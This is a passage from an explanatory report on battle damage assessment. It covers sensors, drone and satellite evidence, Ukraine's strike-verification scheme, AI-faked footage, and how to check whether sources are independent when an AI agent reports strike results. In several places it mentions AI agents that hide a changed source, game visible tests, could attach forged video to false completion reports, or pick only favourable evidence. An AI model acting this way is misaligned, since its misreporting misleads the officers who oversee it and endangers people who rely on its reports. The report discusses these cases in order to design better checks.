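Unreported changes of plan can make the assessment wrong. Suppose the squadron is delayed and the agent switches to another that can attack at 02:40. The drones film a lit headquarters between 01:15 and 02:30 and leave before the bombs fall. The assessment officer would record the strike as failed before it had happened, and nobody would be watching when it did. An unreported change of weapon could also mislead image analysts, who, as Masterson notes, use the weapon type to decide what damage to look for. The risk is realistic,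 since many of the agents that Xu and colleagues tested used a substitute source without disclosing it.

ALSSA expects the assessment plan to change with the operation, and tells assessors not to ignore important events because they are missing from the collection plan. With an agent, the staff should keep every version of the test and the time of each change. If the officer moves the drone window before the strike, the test is still fair. If someone drops the generator count after a drone has filmed a generator running, the original test should stand, and the agent has failed it.

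## Collecting evidence from sensors and human observers

The written test for the power station is based on the number of lights on and generators running at the headquarters. A night camera can record a lit window unless cloud blocks its view, and radar, which works through cloud, can't detect a lamp. Neither can show whether officers inside are still giving orders over battery-powered radios. The delays given below for each source are rough because they depend on distance, radio links and how many other staffs want the same aircraft.

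### Signs that the weapon hit

US doctrine sorts weapon hit indicators into three categories according to how directly someone observed the impact. In the first, a person saw the impact or a camera recorded it. In the second, nobody saw the impact, but there are secondary signs of it, such as smoke or a fresh crater. In the third, the only evidence is a report that the crew released the weapon within its parameters, meaning at a height, speed and distance that should allow it to reach the target.

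Secondary signs are easy to misread. Smoke may come from an earlier strike or from tyres that the defenders set alight. A crater proves that a bomb exploded, but it may be 40 metres from the transformer. When a crew reports releasing a weapon, analysts can only infer what probably happened next, though that inference can be useful if the weapon has a good record.

An AI agent's report based only on its own commands resembles the third category, because it also infers the impact from earlier actions, but it is weaker than a crew's report. Suppose that 90% of bombs released within parameters hit. An agent that has confirmed only that the squadron's computer accepted the order must also assume that a crew flew the mission and released the bomb within parameters. If each of these happens 95% of the time, the chance of a hit is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 81%. The figures are invented, but the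 agent's report can't be more reliable than the crew's while it depends on more assumptions. A sensible rule, though not a current one, would rank such a report below the third category until the agent attaches the aircraft's release data.

Even the first category establishes only a hit. A perfect recording of the missile striking the school in Minab would have belonged in it.

### Video from weapons, aircraft and drones

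A camera in the nose of a weapon sends live pictures to the operator until impact. They show where the weapon was heading, but they stop too early to show the damage. Small attack drones often lose their radio link a few metres above the ground, so the last frames may not even show the impact.

An aircraft's targeting camera can record the flash of a strike from several kilometres away, and headquarters may receive the pictures live or only after the aircraft lands. Dust and smoke usually hide the target for the first minutes, and the crew may have turned for home before they clear. A drone that stays overhead is better for judging effects, because it can film anyone who comes out, starts a generator or drives away. However, its field of view is narrow, so a crew filming the front gate will miss a truck leaving at the back.

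A video can leave out events that would reverse its meaning. CBS News' *Drone video appears to show Russian troops execute 4 Ukrainian POWs* describes two drone recordings of the same incident that the Associated Press analysed together. The Ukrainian prisoners appear to live in one recording but die in the other. Someone with only the first recording could have studied every frame and still reached the wrong conclusion.

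Video can also be good evidence of an attack even when its caption misidentifies the target. Bellini (2026) reports in *Russian drone pilot had 15 seconds* that Russian military channels celebrated footage of the "elimination" of enemy forces in eastern Ukraine. Independent monitors then realised that it showed an attack drone targeting a young civilian.

Forgery is a newer problem. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia is integrating AI models into its cognitive warfare campaign against Ukraine*, Russian sources began in June 2026 to post large numbers of AI-altered flag-raising videos from places that Russian forces had not seized. The institute guesses that some units may have done this to persuade their own leadership that they had met its deadlines, but it doesn't regard the practice as centralised. A unit could realistically attach forged video to a false completion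 report, and so could an AI agent that can generate images. The staff should therefore take video straight from the sensor, through a channel that the reporting unit or agent cannot edit.

### How Ukraine checks drone units' videos

Ukraine reviews strike video on a very large scale because it uses the results to distribute equipment. Under its Army of Drones Bonus programme, units submit video of their strikes and earn points for verified results. They spend the points on drones, ground robots and electronic warfare equipment in an online market, according to *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026). *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) describes how troops upload the video to DELTA, the armed forces' battlefield software, and specialists at Brave1, a government-backed defence technology programme,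 verify it.

The unit that claims the hit therefore does not review its own claim, which is the system's most important feature, though it does supply the video. DELTA also receives live drone feeds, so reviewers may be able to compare an upload with other footage, but neither account describes a rule requiring them to.

Averre notes that a verified hit means the drone struck its designated target, not necessarily that it destroyed it. The defence ministry recorded 257,264 hits in October 2026, up from about 105,800 in January. It also makes the stronger claim that this year's hits killed or seriously injured more than 320,000 Russian soldiers. Video is weaker evidence for casualties than for hits. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a clip in which the drone zooms in on an apparently lifeless face, but the footage can't confirm that the person is dead.

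The October figure averages about 8,300 hits a day. If a reviewer needed three minutes for each video, the work would take 415 hours a day, or 52 people on eight-hour shifts. That is feasible, but three minutes is too short to search for a second recording. If reviewers wrongly accepted 2% of claims, they would credit about 5,100 false hits a month.

The points rules make some errors more tempting than others. Since 4 December 2026, short-range air defence units have earned five times as many points for a jet-powered Geran-4 or Geran-5 drone as for an ordinary Shahed with a piston engine. In April the ministry made a Russian drone operator worth twice as many points as an infantryman. Reviewers must now judge what the target was as well as whether the weapon hit it, but the two types of drone may produce similar fireballs, and a drone operator in a trench may look much like an infantryman.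 A unit can gain points without forging anything by choosing the more valuable label whenever it is in doubt.

Critics mostly object to the scheme on moral grounds. The BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points* asks whether it turns war into a game, and Laichter notes that the ministry publishes rankings of units by points. This objection is serious, but the rankings and rewards also create a practical problem because they give units a reason to aim for whatever the reviewers will accept, as the agents in Vaid's experiments aimed to pass the visible tests.

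The available evidence of actual fraud is poor. Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated fake investigation* reports that Russian channels circulated a video, presented as Ukrainian journalism, alleging that soldiers were uploading fake or outdated footage to DELTA. Ukrinform is Ukraine's state news agency and has a reason to defend the system, but if the video was fabricated, it is not evidence against the system. Its fabrication wouldn't show that the reviewers are accurate either, and neither Laichter nor Averre gives an error rate or mentions an independent audit.

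An audit could be small. If auditors checked 400 randomly chosen hits each month against footage from other drones and found that 5% were false, the false-hit rate among all hits would probably be between 3% and 7%. Some hits would have no other footage, and the auditors would have to count those separately.

### Satellite images

Optical satellites take ordinary photographs from orbit. The sharpest commercial images have pixels about 30 centimetres across, enough to show a collapsed roof or a burnt-out truck but not a cut cable. A satellite passes at fixed times, so an image may be hours or days old when an analyst opens it, and cloud or darkness can make a pass useless. The typical error is missing damage that isn't visible from above, such as when a missile goes through a wall and burns out the rooms under an intact roof.

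Radar satellites send out radio waves and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. Analysts usually compare two passes to find changes. A collapsed building changes the echo, but so can a moved vehicle or wet ground, and tall buildings distort the image around them. Radar is good for finding places that deserve a closer look, but poor for finding out whether a building has electricity.

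Satellite images can show damage without showing how much it affects operations, and the 2026 Iran war produced several public examples. ABC News' *Iran hit at least 3 bases hosting US assets in latest strikes* (2026) used images from 12 July that showed an apparent hole in a warehouse roof at the US Navy's 5th Fleet headquarters in Bahrain and a partly destroyed building at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar. Sam Lair of the Foreign Policy Research Institute thought the damage at Al Udeid probably made flight operations slightly harder to sustain, but called the operational impact "unclear". Much of the sensitive material and many of the people had left the base before the war. Lair didn't know how much had returned, and the images couldn't show whether the building was full or empty.

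An Associated Press investigation, which appears in Ynet's *First the radars, then the rest* (2026), combined satellite images with interviews with four regional officials who knew about the damage. It found that more than 115 strikes had damaged or destroyed structures at 26 sites through August. In the first two days, strikes destroyed the protective enclosures around American radars in Kuwait and Bahrain. A wrecked enclosure is strong evidence of physical damage, but an analyst still has to infer the state of the radar inside. Officials could add facts that were hard to establish from satellite images, such as Washington's transfer of aircraft and air defence systems out of the Gulf.

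US Central Command repeatedly declined to give detailed assessments, citing operational security, so outsiders depended heavily on commercial satellite images. ABC News published its analysis four days after the satellites took the pictures, so buyers could get images of some bases within four days in mid-July. The AP investigation, published at the end of October, included some images from 23 and 24 July. Companies may have supplied images of other sites more slowly, or held some back at other times in the war. An imagery company can delay or refuse a sale, on its own initiative or under government pressure, and is most likely to do so during fighting. A plan to confirm an agent's report with commercial images should therefore name a second source.

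### Heat, signals and open sources

Infrared cameras record heat, so they work at night and can reveal a running engine under a tarpaulin. A drone can send infrared video as fast as any other video. People often mistake warmth for activity, but a generator that stopped 20 minutes ago is still warm, and so is a wall that stood in the sun all afternoon. To find out whether a generator is running, a drone crew should take two readings some time apart, because a stopped engine cools. Around dawn and dusk, vehicles may be almost the same temperature as the ground, which makes them hard to pick out.

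Signals intelligence, the interception of radio and radar transmissions, is often the best remote evidence of whether equipment still works. If a radar transmits after a strike, it still works, even if it looks destroyed in photographs. Specialists can recognise a known radar within minutes, while decoding or translating speech may take days. Silence is much harder to interpret. The crew may be dead, but they may also have switched off the radar to avoid a second attack, or started communicating by cable instead of radio. An analyst who counts every silent radar as destroyed will overestimate the damage.

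Open sources, such as local news, social media posts and the enemy's own statements, are useful where no friendly sensor can stay overhead. RBC-Ukraine's *Точно в ціль*, on how Ukraine confirms its long-range drone strikes inside Russia, quotes manufacturers who say that confirmation always draws on a set of sources: data from the units, intelligence, open sources, photographs and video, satellite images, enemy messages and secondary signs of damage. The manufacturers add that public confirmation can reveal tactics, so the public record of such strikes is probably less complete than the military one.

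Social media posts can appear within minutes, but the first one is often incomplete. In a case from April 2025, the Centre for Information Resilience's *Footage reveals Russian drone strike on marked medical convoy* began with a clip from one Telegram channel, and a longer video of the same strike appeared on another channel the next day. The centre verified that one medical vehicle was badly damaged and two people were lightly injured. It notes that attacks on evacuation vehicles are usually hard to verify because volunteers often drive unmarked ones.

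Open sources are also a biased sample. ABC News says of its own checks that "you can only verify the images you have". People film burning refineries but rarely undamaged ones, and in some places the police arrest people for filming. A lack of posts is therefore weak evidence that a strike failed. Even when there are many posts, they may all be copies of one clip.

### Automated damage assessment

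Programs can now do some image analysis. A typical program outlines each building in an image taken before an attack, compares it with an image taken afterwards, and labels the building intact, damaged or destroyed. It takes minutes to assess a whole city, a job that might take analysts days.

Overall accuracy can be almost meaningless for a program that labels buildings as damaged or intact. Suppose an attack damages 50 of a town's 1,000 buildings. A program that labels every building intact is 95% accurate but finds none of the damage. A more useful program might find 80% of the damaged buildings and wrongly flag 5% of the intact ones. It would then flag 40 damaged buildings and about 48 intact ones, so more than half of its alarms would be false. If it found only 60% of the damaged buildings in an unfamiliar city with the same share of damage, and wrongly flagged 10% of the intact ones,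 about three quarters of its alarms would be false.

Although these numbers are invented, performance really can drop in an unfamiliar place, because building materials, camera angles and seasons differ. Much of the public training data also shows earthquakes, storms and floods. A flood leaves different traces from a missile that makes one small hole in a warehouse roof. A buyer should therefore ask for results from a disaster or war zone that the developers kept entirely out of the training data. A good result on other streets of the same city is much less informative.

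Averre reports that Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform holds about five million labelled battlefield images and that the existing Avengers detection system analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month. Like most of the figures for Maven, these measure volume. The platform trains programs to recognise targets. Recognising a tank is a different task from judging whether it still works, so a program that is excellent at recognising tanks could mark a burnt-out wreck as a new target.

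For now, the safest use of programs that detect damage in images is to decide which images a person should look at first. If a program flags no damage at a transformer, the assessment officer should still open the image.

### Cross-cueing

Sensors have different strengths, so staffs often use one to direct another, which is called cross-cueing. In the hypothetical example below, the headquarters is dark after the strike on the power station, and the commander wants to know whether its officers are still working from a truck.

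| Time | Step | What the staff now know |
|---|---|---|
| 01:20 | An aircraft picks up a transmission that resembles the headquarters' radio traffic. Its crew places the source in an oval 3 km long and 1 km wide. | Someone is transmitting, in roughly this area. |
| 01:22 | The assessment officer sends the oval and the time to the crew of a radar aircraft. | Nothing new. |
| 01:30 | The radar image shows four truck-sized metal objects in the oval. | There are candidates, of unknown type. |
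| 01:34 | The officer sends all four positions to a drone crew. | Nothing new. |
| 01:47 | The drone's heat camera shows two trucks with warm engines, one with a raised mast. | One truck looks like a radio truck. |
| 01:52 | The aircraft picks up a second transmission and its crew draws a smaller oval, which still contains the truck with the mast. | The location fits, but the truck's owner is still uncertain. |

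The search takes 32 minutes and ends well before the 02:45 deadline. No single sensor could have done it as quickly. The drone crew would have needed hours to film the whole valley, and the signals crew could not have picked out a truck.

The second sensor can mislead because it points only where the first one directed it. If analysts draw ovals that contain the transmitter nine times in ten, the truck carrying it is outside the oval one time in ten, and a drone crew searching inside will not find it. They may find another truck instead. If an oval of this size in farming country usually contains a truck with a warm engine, finding one is weak evidence. A raised mast is better evidence because fewer trucks have one.

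A mistaken identification can pass down the chain in the same way. If the officer's message asks the drone crew to "confirm the command truck", the crew will tend to see a command truck, and may accept a refrigerated lorry with an aerial as one. The final report would then list signals, radar and infrared as three sources, even though the identification rested on one guess at 01:20.

Staff can reduce these errors with little effort. The cue should give the place, the time and the size of the possible error, but not the first analyst's conclusion. The second crew should search beyond the area of possible error and describe everything there that fits, including objects nobody asked about. If an AI agent sends the cues, its software should also record which detection prompted which search, so that an officer can tell how many sources were independent. These are proposals for agents, not current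 practice. They take some time, and a crew with ten minutes of fuel left may have to go straight to the likeliest point.

### Observers on the ground

A person near the target can notice things that no sensor was set up to detect. A forward controller, a soldier who directs aircraft or artillery onto a target, usually watches the result and can radio a report within a minute or two. The controller may hear a generator start or notice that guards are still changing shifts.

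Controllers on the ground have a narrow view of the target, which terrain, walls or dust may hide. They also have a stake in the result. If they asked for the strike because they were under fire and the shooting stops, they may naturally report that the target is destroyed when the enemy has only taken cover. A controller who chose the wrong building will also watch the wrong building afterwards. A controller's report is therefore excellent evidence that an explosion occurred, but somewhat weaker evidence that the strike had its intended effect.

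Drones have not made reconnaissance soldiers unnecessary. Allard (2026), in *Why drones can't replace Ukraine's reconnaissance soldiers*, describes reconnaissance as one of the Ukrainian army's most dangerous roles. That danger is the strongest reason to use a drone whenever one can do the job.

A ground assessment team that visits the site after a strike can enter buildings, open a generator's fuel tank, collect documents and question people. Bell (2004), in *Battle Damage Assessment*, set *Marine Corps Gazette* readers a fictional exercise about the risks of such visits. A platoon lands by helicopter with a camera team and intelligence specialists to inspect a bombed training camp. Intelligence staff have told the platoon that current images show a secure area, but an armed convoy is 20 to 30 minutes away and the transport helicopters can't return for 45. The escort helicopters attack the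 convoy once and then leave for lack of fuel.

The platoon went to check one report and immediately had to rely on two others. The images had been wrong or out of date about the enemy. The helicopter crews then reported "destroying or damaging" two or three trucks, and by the exercise's count the other trucks held 25 to 30 fighters. But each truck carried about six people, so a dozen or more may have survived in the damaged ones. If the platoon leader counts damaged trucks as destroyed, the platoon could face a larger force than it expects.

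Sending a team to the site is worthwhile only when the answer matters a great deal and no remote sensor can provide it, such as when a commander must know whether a laboratory held chemical weapons. With 45 minutes on the ground, the team will hurry and photograph what is easy to reach, so the commander should ask which buildings it did not enter.

Local residents can sometimes answer the same questions, such as whether the lights are on, without a helicopter. But they may repeat rumours, favour one side, or face prison or worse for passing on information, so a staff should not ask them for something that a drone can film.

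Inspections after the fighting are the most thorough. Inspectors can spend days at a site, measure craters, identify weapon fragments and interview the people who worked there. But the site has changed by the time they arrive. Owners tow away vehicles and repair roofs, and scrap dealers take the metal. If three weapons hit a vehicle, inspectors may not be able to tell which one disabled it. They also can't count the vehicles that drove away, and people who lived through an attack may misremember its date or the order of events.

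Such findings come far too late for the commander who had to decide at 03:00. They could still help measure how often an agent's reports are true, because inspectors can settle cases in which every remote sensor was ambiguous. The staff would have to keep the agent's original reports, with their times and attached evidence, until they can be checked by someone who can safely visit the site, which may take years.

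## Checking that sources are independent and combining them

Sources are independent when their errors don't share a cause, so one being wrong doesn't make the others more likely to be wrong. By 02:30, the officer judging the strike on the power station may have a drone clip, a heat image and a local Telegram post that all indicate the headquarters is dark. If the three are independent, their agreement is strong evidence. But if the post reuses the drone clip, and one program interpreted both the clip and the heat image, the officer has little more than one source.

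### One source in several places

The simplest shared cause is repetition. A drone crew radios that the building is dark, a brigade copies this into its summary, an intelligence cell quotes the summary, and an AI agent finds both documents and cites them as two sources. Analysts call it circular reporting when a claim comes back through other people's reports and looks like confirmation. The OSINTion's *Source Reliability Is Not a Property of the Source*, a newsletter for open-source analysts, warns that a claim can now complete this cycle in hours. Tracing the citations back is the only way to find out how many original sources exist. Repetition can also be deliberate. Ferguson's *Misinformed*, a Marine Corps University Press article that deals with Iraq, warns that people have exploited open sources to build false consensus.

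Official databases can repeat an error too. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, US bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The CIA's director explained the mistake to Congress two months later (Tenet, 1999, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*). An intelligence officer had used maps to work out the coordinates of a Yugoslav military procurement office from its street address, with a technique that gives only an approximate location. The officer picked the wrong building, about 300 metres from the real office. The CIA reviewed the target at three meetings without discussing the method, and military reviewers then assumed the location was accurate.

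The reviewers checked the coordinates only against what a mapping analyst had entered in a database. Tenet called this a "circular process" that did not uncover the original error. They also searched for embassies and other protected sites nearby, but every database that listed the Chinese embassy put it at the site it had left in 1996, about four miles away. Most people in the process used the same 1997 map, which had the same error, according to the Department of Defense's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing*.

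Better evidence was available from American officials who had visited the new embassy, but nobody involved in the targeting consulted them. Another intelligence officer, who had no role in choosing the target, remembered that the procurement office was a block away. He phoned the task force in Naples three days before the strike and again that night, when the aircraft was already on its way. He was recalling information he had seen years earlier, so his warning did not depend on the faulty map work. The same databases would probably have misled anyone assessing the damage too.

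A shared clock can cause a similar problem. Suppose the lights at the headquarters go out at 01:00 and a backup generator restores them at 01:40. If the server that stores all the recordings runs 40 minutes fast, it will stamp footage from 01:35 as 02:15. A drone clip and a heat image will both appear to show a dark building at 02:15, when the lights had been on for 35 minutes.

Two drones can also share a blind spot. If both approach from the south to avoid air defences, the same wall may hide a running generator from both cameras. A picture from the north would be more useful than another from the south, even if it were blurrier.

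### One model interpreting every feed

A staff could use the same AI model to interpret drone video, infrared images and intercepted messages. The interpretations would then not be independent, even though the sensors are separate. If the model mistakes a generator under a tarpaulin for a water tank, it may do so in every picture.

Using models from different companies probably helps less than a buyer would expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so choosing more accurate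 models may make the sources less independent.

Models may also be related without the buyer knowing. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models.

A majority vote can fail when sources make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models, and those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority did not always choose it.

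These results are partly due to the multiple-choice format, because people also tend to pick the same tempting wrong answers. Forecasting is a better test because it doesn't offer a list of wrong answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. None of these studies tested models on images of damage, and many of the models are old, so the exact figures don't carry over to a 2026 targeting system. But the studies are a good reason not to count three models' readings of one video as three sources.

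The same problem affects a model that judges an agent's work. Kim and colleagues found that judge models gave overly high ratings to less accurate models, especially those from the same company, because a judge accepts a wrong answer that it would have given itself. At least one source should therefore reach the officer without passing through a language model. A person could look at the video, or a simple program could measure the brightness of the windows.

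### What a second source adds

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much a new piece of evidence should change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A belief of 70% means odds of 70 to 30, or 2.33. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the effect is real ÷ chance of this evidence if it is not)

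Suppose an agent reports that the headquarters has lost power, and the officer puts the chance that this is true at 70%, slightly lower than the robot agents' claims of success warranted. Each available source detects a real blackout 90% of the time and wrongly reports one 20% of the time when the power is on. These rates are invented, but a staff could measure its own by auditing past missions.

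If one source reports a blackout, the officer multiplies the earlier odds of 2.33 by 4.5 (0.9 ÷ 0.2). The new odds are 10.5 to 1, a probability of about 91%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100 such reports by the agent, 70 are true and 30 are false. The source also reports a blackout in 63 of the true cases and 6 of the false ones, so 63 of the 69 supported reports are true.

A second, independent source that also reports a blackout multiplies the odds by 4.5 again, which raises the belief from 91% to about 98%. If the second source is a copy of the first, it would match the first whether or not the power was out, so the belief stays at 91%.

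Most real cases fall in between. Suppose the second source copies the first half the time and observes independently the other half. It then agrees with a correct first report 95% of the time and with a false one 60% of the time. Its agreement raises the odds by a factor of only 1.58 (0.95 ÷ 0.6), which brings the officer's belief to about 94%, just under the 95% that US doctrine requires for "confirmed". With these rates, the second source would have to copy less than about 40% of the time for the belief to reach 95%.

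Now suppose the second source is independent and reports that the lights are on. It would do this 10% of the time if the blackout were real and 80% of the time if it were not, so the officer divides the odds by eight. The belief falls to about 57%, lower than before either report. The second report outweighs the first because these sources miss a real blackout less often than they report a false one. The officer should first check whether both reports cover the same building at the same time, since a generator may have started in between. If the disagreement remains, the officer would need two more independent positive reports to raise the belief above 95%.

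| Evidence after the agent's report | Belief that the power is out |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| One positive source | 91% |
| Two positive sources, the second a copy | 91% |
| Two positive sources, the second a copy half the time | 94% |
| Two independent positive sources | 98% |
| One positive and one negative source, independent | 57% |
| Two positive sources that the agent picked from six | 87% |

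In the last row, the agent chooses what the reviewer sees. Suppose it has six independent sources and passes on two positive ones whenever it can find them. If the blackout is real, it will almost always find two. If the power is still on, it will find two false positives about 34% of the time. The two items therefore raise the belief only to 87%, which makes them weaker evidence than one source that the officer chose without knowing its result. An honest agent could do this if it were told to "attach supporting evidence". The officer should ask for everything the agent had, including the unclear clips.

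A shared error also limits what any number of sources can achieve. Suppose that in 6 of the 30 false reports, every sensor is pointed at the wrong building because of one bad coordinate, and that building is dark. Even if the sources ruled out every other false report and supported every true one, only 70 of the remaining 76 reports would be true, or 92%. Checking the coordinate would then improve accuracy more than additional drone flights would.

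The calculation is easy to misuse. If the agent watched the drone video before it reported success, the 70% may already reflect that video, and the officer shouldn't count it again in full. The result also depends on the starting belief. Two independent positive sources raise a belief of 50% to about 95%, but a belief of 40% only to 93%. An officer who can't defend the inputs should treat the result as a rough guide. Comparing copied with independent sources is still useful, because copying weakens the evidence whatever the exact rates are.

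### Decoys and faked damage

The calculation so far assumes that errors are accidental. An enemy who knows what the sensors detect can cause the same error in several of them at once.

A decoy is a false target, such as an inflatable launcher, and a drone can record a genuine hit on one. A metal frame can make the decoy look real on radar, and a small heater can do the same on infrared. A camera, a radar and an infrared sensor may therefore all be fooled together, even though they normally fail for different reasons. Secondary signs are harder to fake. A real launcher full of missiles may burn and explode for several minutes after a hit, but an inflatable one won't.

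The enemy can also fake damage to avoid another attack, for example by painting craters on a runway. Faking a blackout is even easier, because it only takes turning off the lights. Suppose the headquarters turns off its lights after 80% of failed strikes. A dark building is then almost as likely after a failure as after a success, so it raises the officer's belief only from 70% to 72%. A second camera wouldn't help, since it would show the same dark windows. Intercepted radio traffic or the heat from a generator might help.

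An enemy may instead hide real damage, perhaps by repairing a roof and leaving the equipment underneath broken, so that the attacker wastes bombs on it. Sometimes the side that took the losses exaggerates them. According to Wikipedia's *Battle damage assessment*, the British military misled the media about its casualties after Argentine aircraft attacked British troops at Bluff Cove in the Falklands in 1982. Fewer than 50 people had died, but reports put the number of killed and wounded at 400 to 900. The article suggests that this contributed to weak Argentine resistance later, which is hard to verify. An enemy's admission of heavy losses can be false even when it seems to be against the enemy's interest.

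### AI-altered footage in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced many altered videos, but the evidence about who ordered them and who lost their jobs over them is much weaker than the evidence that the videos exist.

The Institute for the Study of War counted at least 35 videos from June to August 2026 that it suspected were altered with AI. Detection software flagged at least 10 of them with high confidence. Some errors were obvious to a careful viewer. In one video, a Russian flag seems to melt into a roof, and in another, a soldier with impossible proportions suddenly disappears. The institute thinks the total is probably higher, because the software sometimes misses alterations that a trained observer can see.

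Analysts often check a video by geolocation, which means matching its buildings and roads to a map. This didn't expose the fakes, because their makers had inserted soldiers and flags into real footage of the place. Geolocation can still catch old footage from another town, but it can't establish that the soldiers in a video were ever there.

Strike footage can be doctored too. *Russian forces keep faking sweeping advances with AI* (Katola, 2026) describes a clip that a Russian military blogger posted on 15 November, purportedly showing an artillery strike in Druzhkivka. The Institute for the Study of War cited it as AI-doctored.

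It is less certain how far units use such footage to deceive their own commanders. The institute reports that Russia's 36th Motorized Rifle Brigade exaggerated how much ground it held. Its source is Kostyantyn Mashovets, a Ukrainian military observer, who reported in March that the brigade's superiors had investigated it and found the exaggeration. He may well be right, but he is on one side of the war, and the exaggerated reports he described came before the AI videos.

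The institute also writes, without qualification, that Russian commanders have punished subordinates for using AI-altered footage, but its evidence is weaker than this wording suggests. On 30 July, a source that covers Russia's northern group of forces claimed that the group's commander had dismissed the head of the 127th Motorized Rifle Regiment and one of his battalion commanders after the unit published altered footage. In December, the military analyst Rob Lee reported the dismissal of another regiment commander, near Dobropillia, and the institute discussed what it would mean if true, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian regiment commander reportedly fired for using AI to fake battlefield gains* (2026). The two reports concern different officers, so neither confirms the other, but together they make it somewhat more likely that such punishments happen.

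Rydman (2026), in *Venäjän joukoissa leviää tekoälyhuijaus, sotilaita lähetetään verilöylyyn*, passes on a Russian military blogger's broader claim that distorted reports create a false picture as they move up the chain of command. According to the Finnish headline, soldiers are being sent into a bloodbath. This is testimony rather than a documented case, but the danger is realistic. A commander who believes a village is in friendly hands may send troops down a road that the enemy still covers.

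Katola's article and The New Voice of Ukraine's report on the dismissal both rely heavily on the Institute for the Study of War, so they and the institute are not three independent confirmations. BBC News Ukraine is a separate origin because it had its own sources in the Ukrainian military command, though those sources have an interest in the story. The Financial Times also reported on the practice, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian military generates AI deepfakes to claim territorial gains in Ukraine* (2026). Its reporting would add most if its reporters had examined evidence that the institute had not.

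Both sides accuse each other of faking footage. Life.ru's *Развеян ИИ-фейк украинской армии якобы с флагом в Константиновке* (2026) reports that in July, Russia's southern group of forces claimed a Ukrainian video of a flag in Kostyantynivka was AI-generated. Life.ru receives Russian state funding, and its report does not prove that the video was fake. A claim of forgery needs evidence as much as a claim of success does, particularly because a unit could dismiss genuine footage of its own failure as fake.

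### Tracing each item to its origin

An officer can find most duplicates by asking where each item came from. The procedure below is a proposal for checking evidence that an AI agent submits.

1. Follow each item back to the person or sensor that observed the event. If the trail ends at an unsigned summary, mark the origin as unknown.
2. Get the original recording from the sensor's own storage, with the minutes before and after the clip.
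3. Group all items that have the same origin and count them once.
4. For the remaining items, compare the source of the coordinates, the clock, the direction of view, and the person or model that interpreted them. Note whether one detection prompted the search that produced another.
5. Ask what single mistake or trick could make all of them wrong, and check for that next.

Suppose the agent submits five items to support its claim of a blackout. The officer might find the following:

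| Item | Origin | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Drone clip of dark windows | Night camera, south side, 01:40 | One source |
| Telegram post with video | The same clip, cropped | Nothing new |
| Intelligence summary: "headquarters without power" | An analyst who watched the clip | Nothing new |
| Infrared image with no warm generator | Second drone, north side, 02:10 | A second source, if a person reads it or a different program does |
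| Language model's rating: "blackout very likely" | All four items above | Nothing new |

The five items come from two sources. The officer should still check whether both drone crews got the building's position from the same target file. If they did, someone could compare the building in the video with an independent description of the headquarters, which might take only a few minutes.

Software could do much of the tracing if every file carried a record of its origin and later changes, and if the agent couldn't edit that record. But even a complete record wouldn't show that the dark windows were a trick.

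### When one clear video is enough

A commander might reasonably object that checking several sources is excessive when a good video shows the result. US doctrine doesn't always require a second source, because it allows an analyst to call damage "confirmed" on the evidence of one or more objective sources.

The calculation supports the objection. To get from 70% to 95%, the officer needs evidence about eight times as likely if the effect is real as if it is not. A source that detects 90% of real effects is enough on its own if it wrongly reports an effect in no more than about 11% of failures. A very clear video might detect 95% of real effects and wrongly report one in only 2% of failures. That would raise the officer's belief to about 99%, higher than the two independent but mediocre sources in the table raise it.

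Suppose a commander wants to close a bridge to trucks, and a surveillance drone's daylight video shows a whole span lying in the river. The video shows the effect itself, the riverbanks identify the place, and the enemy could hardly fake the missing span. If the officer gets the video directly from the drone and knows when it was filmed, waiting for another source would add little.

The headquarters is a harder case, because a dark window suggests a blackout but doesn't prove one, since the enemy can switch off the lights. A second source is also worth demanding when the unit or agent that claims success supplied the video, when the target was identified from an old database, or when troops will die if the report is wrong. Even a clear video can leave out the decisive moment, as with the Ukrainian prisoners.

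The second source should be able to expose the most likely error in the first. For the school in Minab, that might have been a recent photograph of the schoolyard or someone who knew the town.

If every report needed two sources, copies of a single source could easily satisfy the rule, and an agent that has learned to pass checks would soon find such copies. A better rule would require the officer to write down how the first source could be wrong and which evidence rules that out. If the only second source available is a Telegram post that may reuse the drone clip, the officer would do better to watch the full recording.

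## Assessing the result in phases

After watching the full drone recording, the officer may be convinced that the headquarters went dark. The commander will then want to know how badly the bombs damaged the power station, when it could run again, and whether the enemy's air defences are any weaker. US doctrine divides battle damage assessment into three phases because the first answer may take minutes and the last may take months. A commander can act on an early answer as long as nobody treats it as the answer to a later question.

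### Damage, function and the wider system

Phase 1 estimates the physical damage to the target, or the physical change if the attack broke nothing. Analysts in the command that ordered the strike usually produce the estimate, often from a single source such as one drone video. At the power station, they might report that the bombs destroyed two of the three transformers. The commander can use this report to order a second attack while aircraft are still nearby, or to send a drone for a closer look. The report isn't enough to justify a ground attack that depends on the headquarters having no power.

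Phase 2 estimates how much of its function the target has lost and how long it will take to recover. Intelligence staff at a joint headquarters normally lead this work, often with help from specialists elsewhere. They draw on all available sources, including intercepted signals, human reports and engineering knowledge. If the station keeps a spare transformer, repairs may take a few days, but a new large transformer can take more than a year to arrive. Planners use phase 2 to decide whether and when to strike again.

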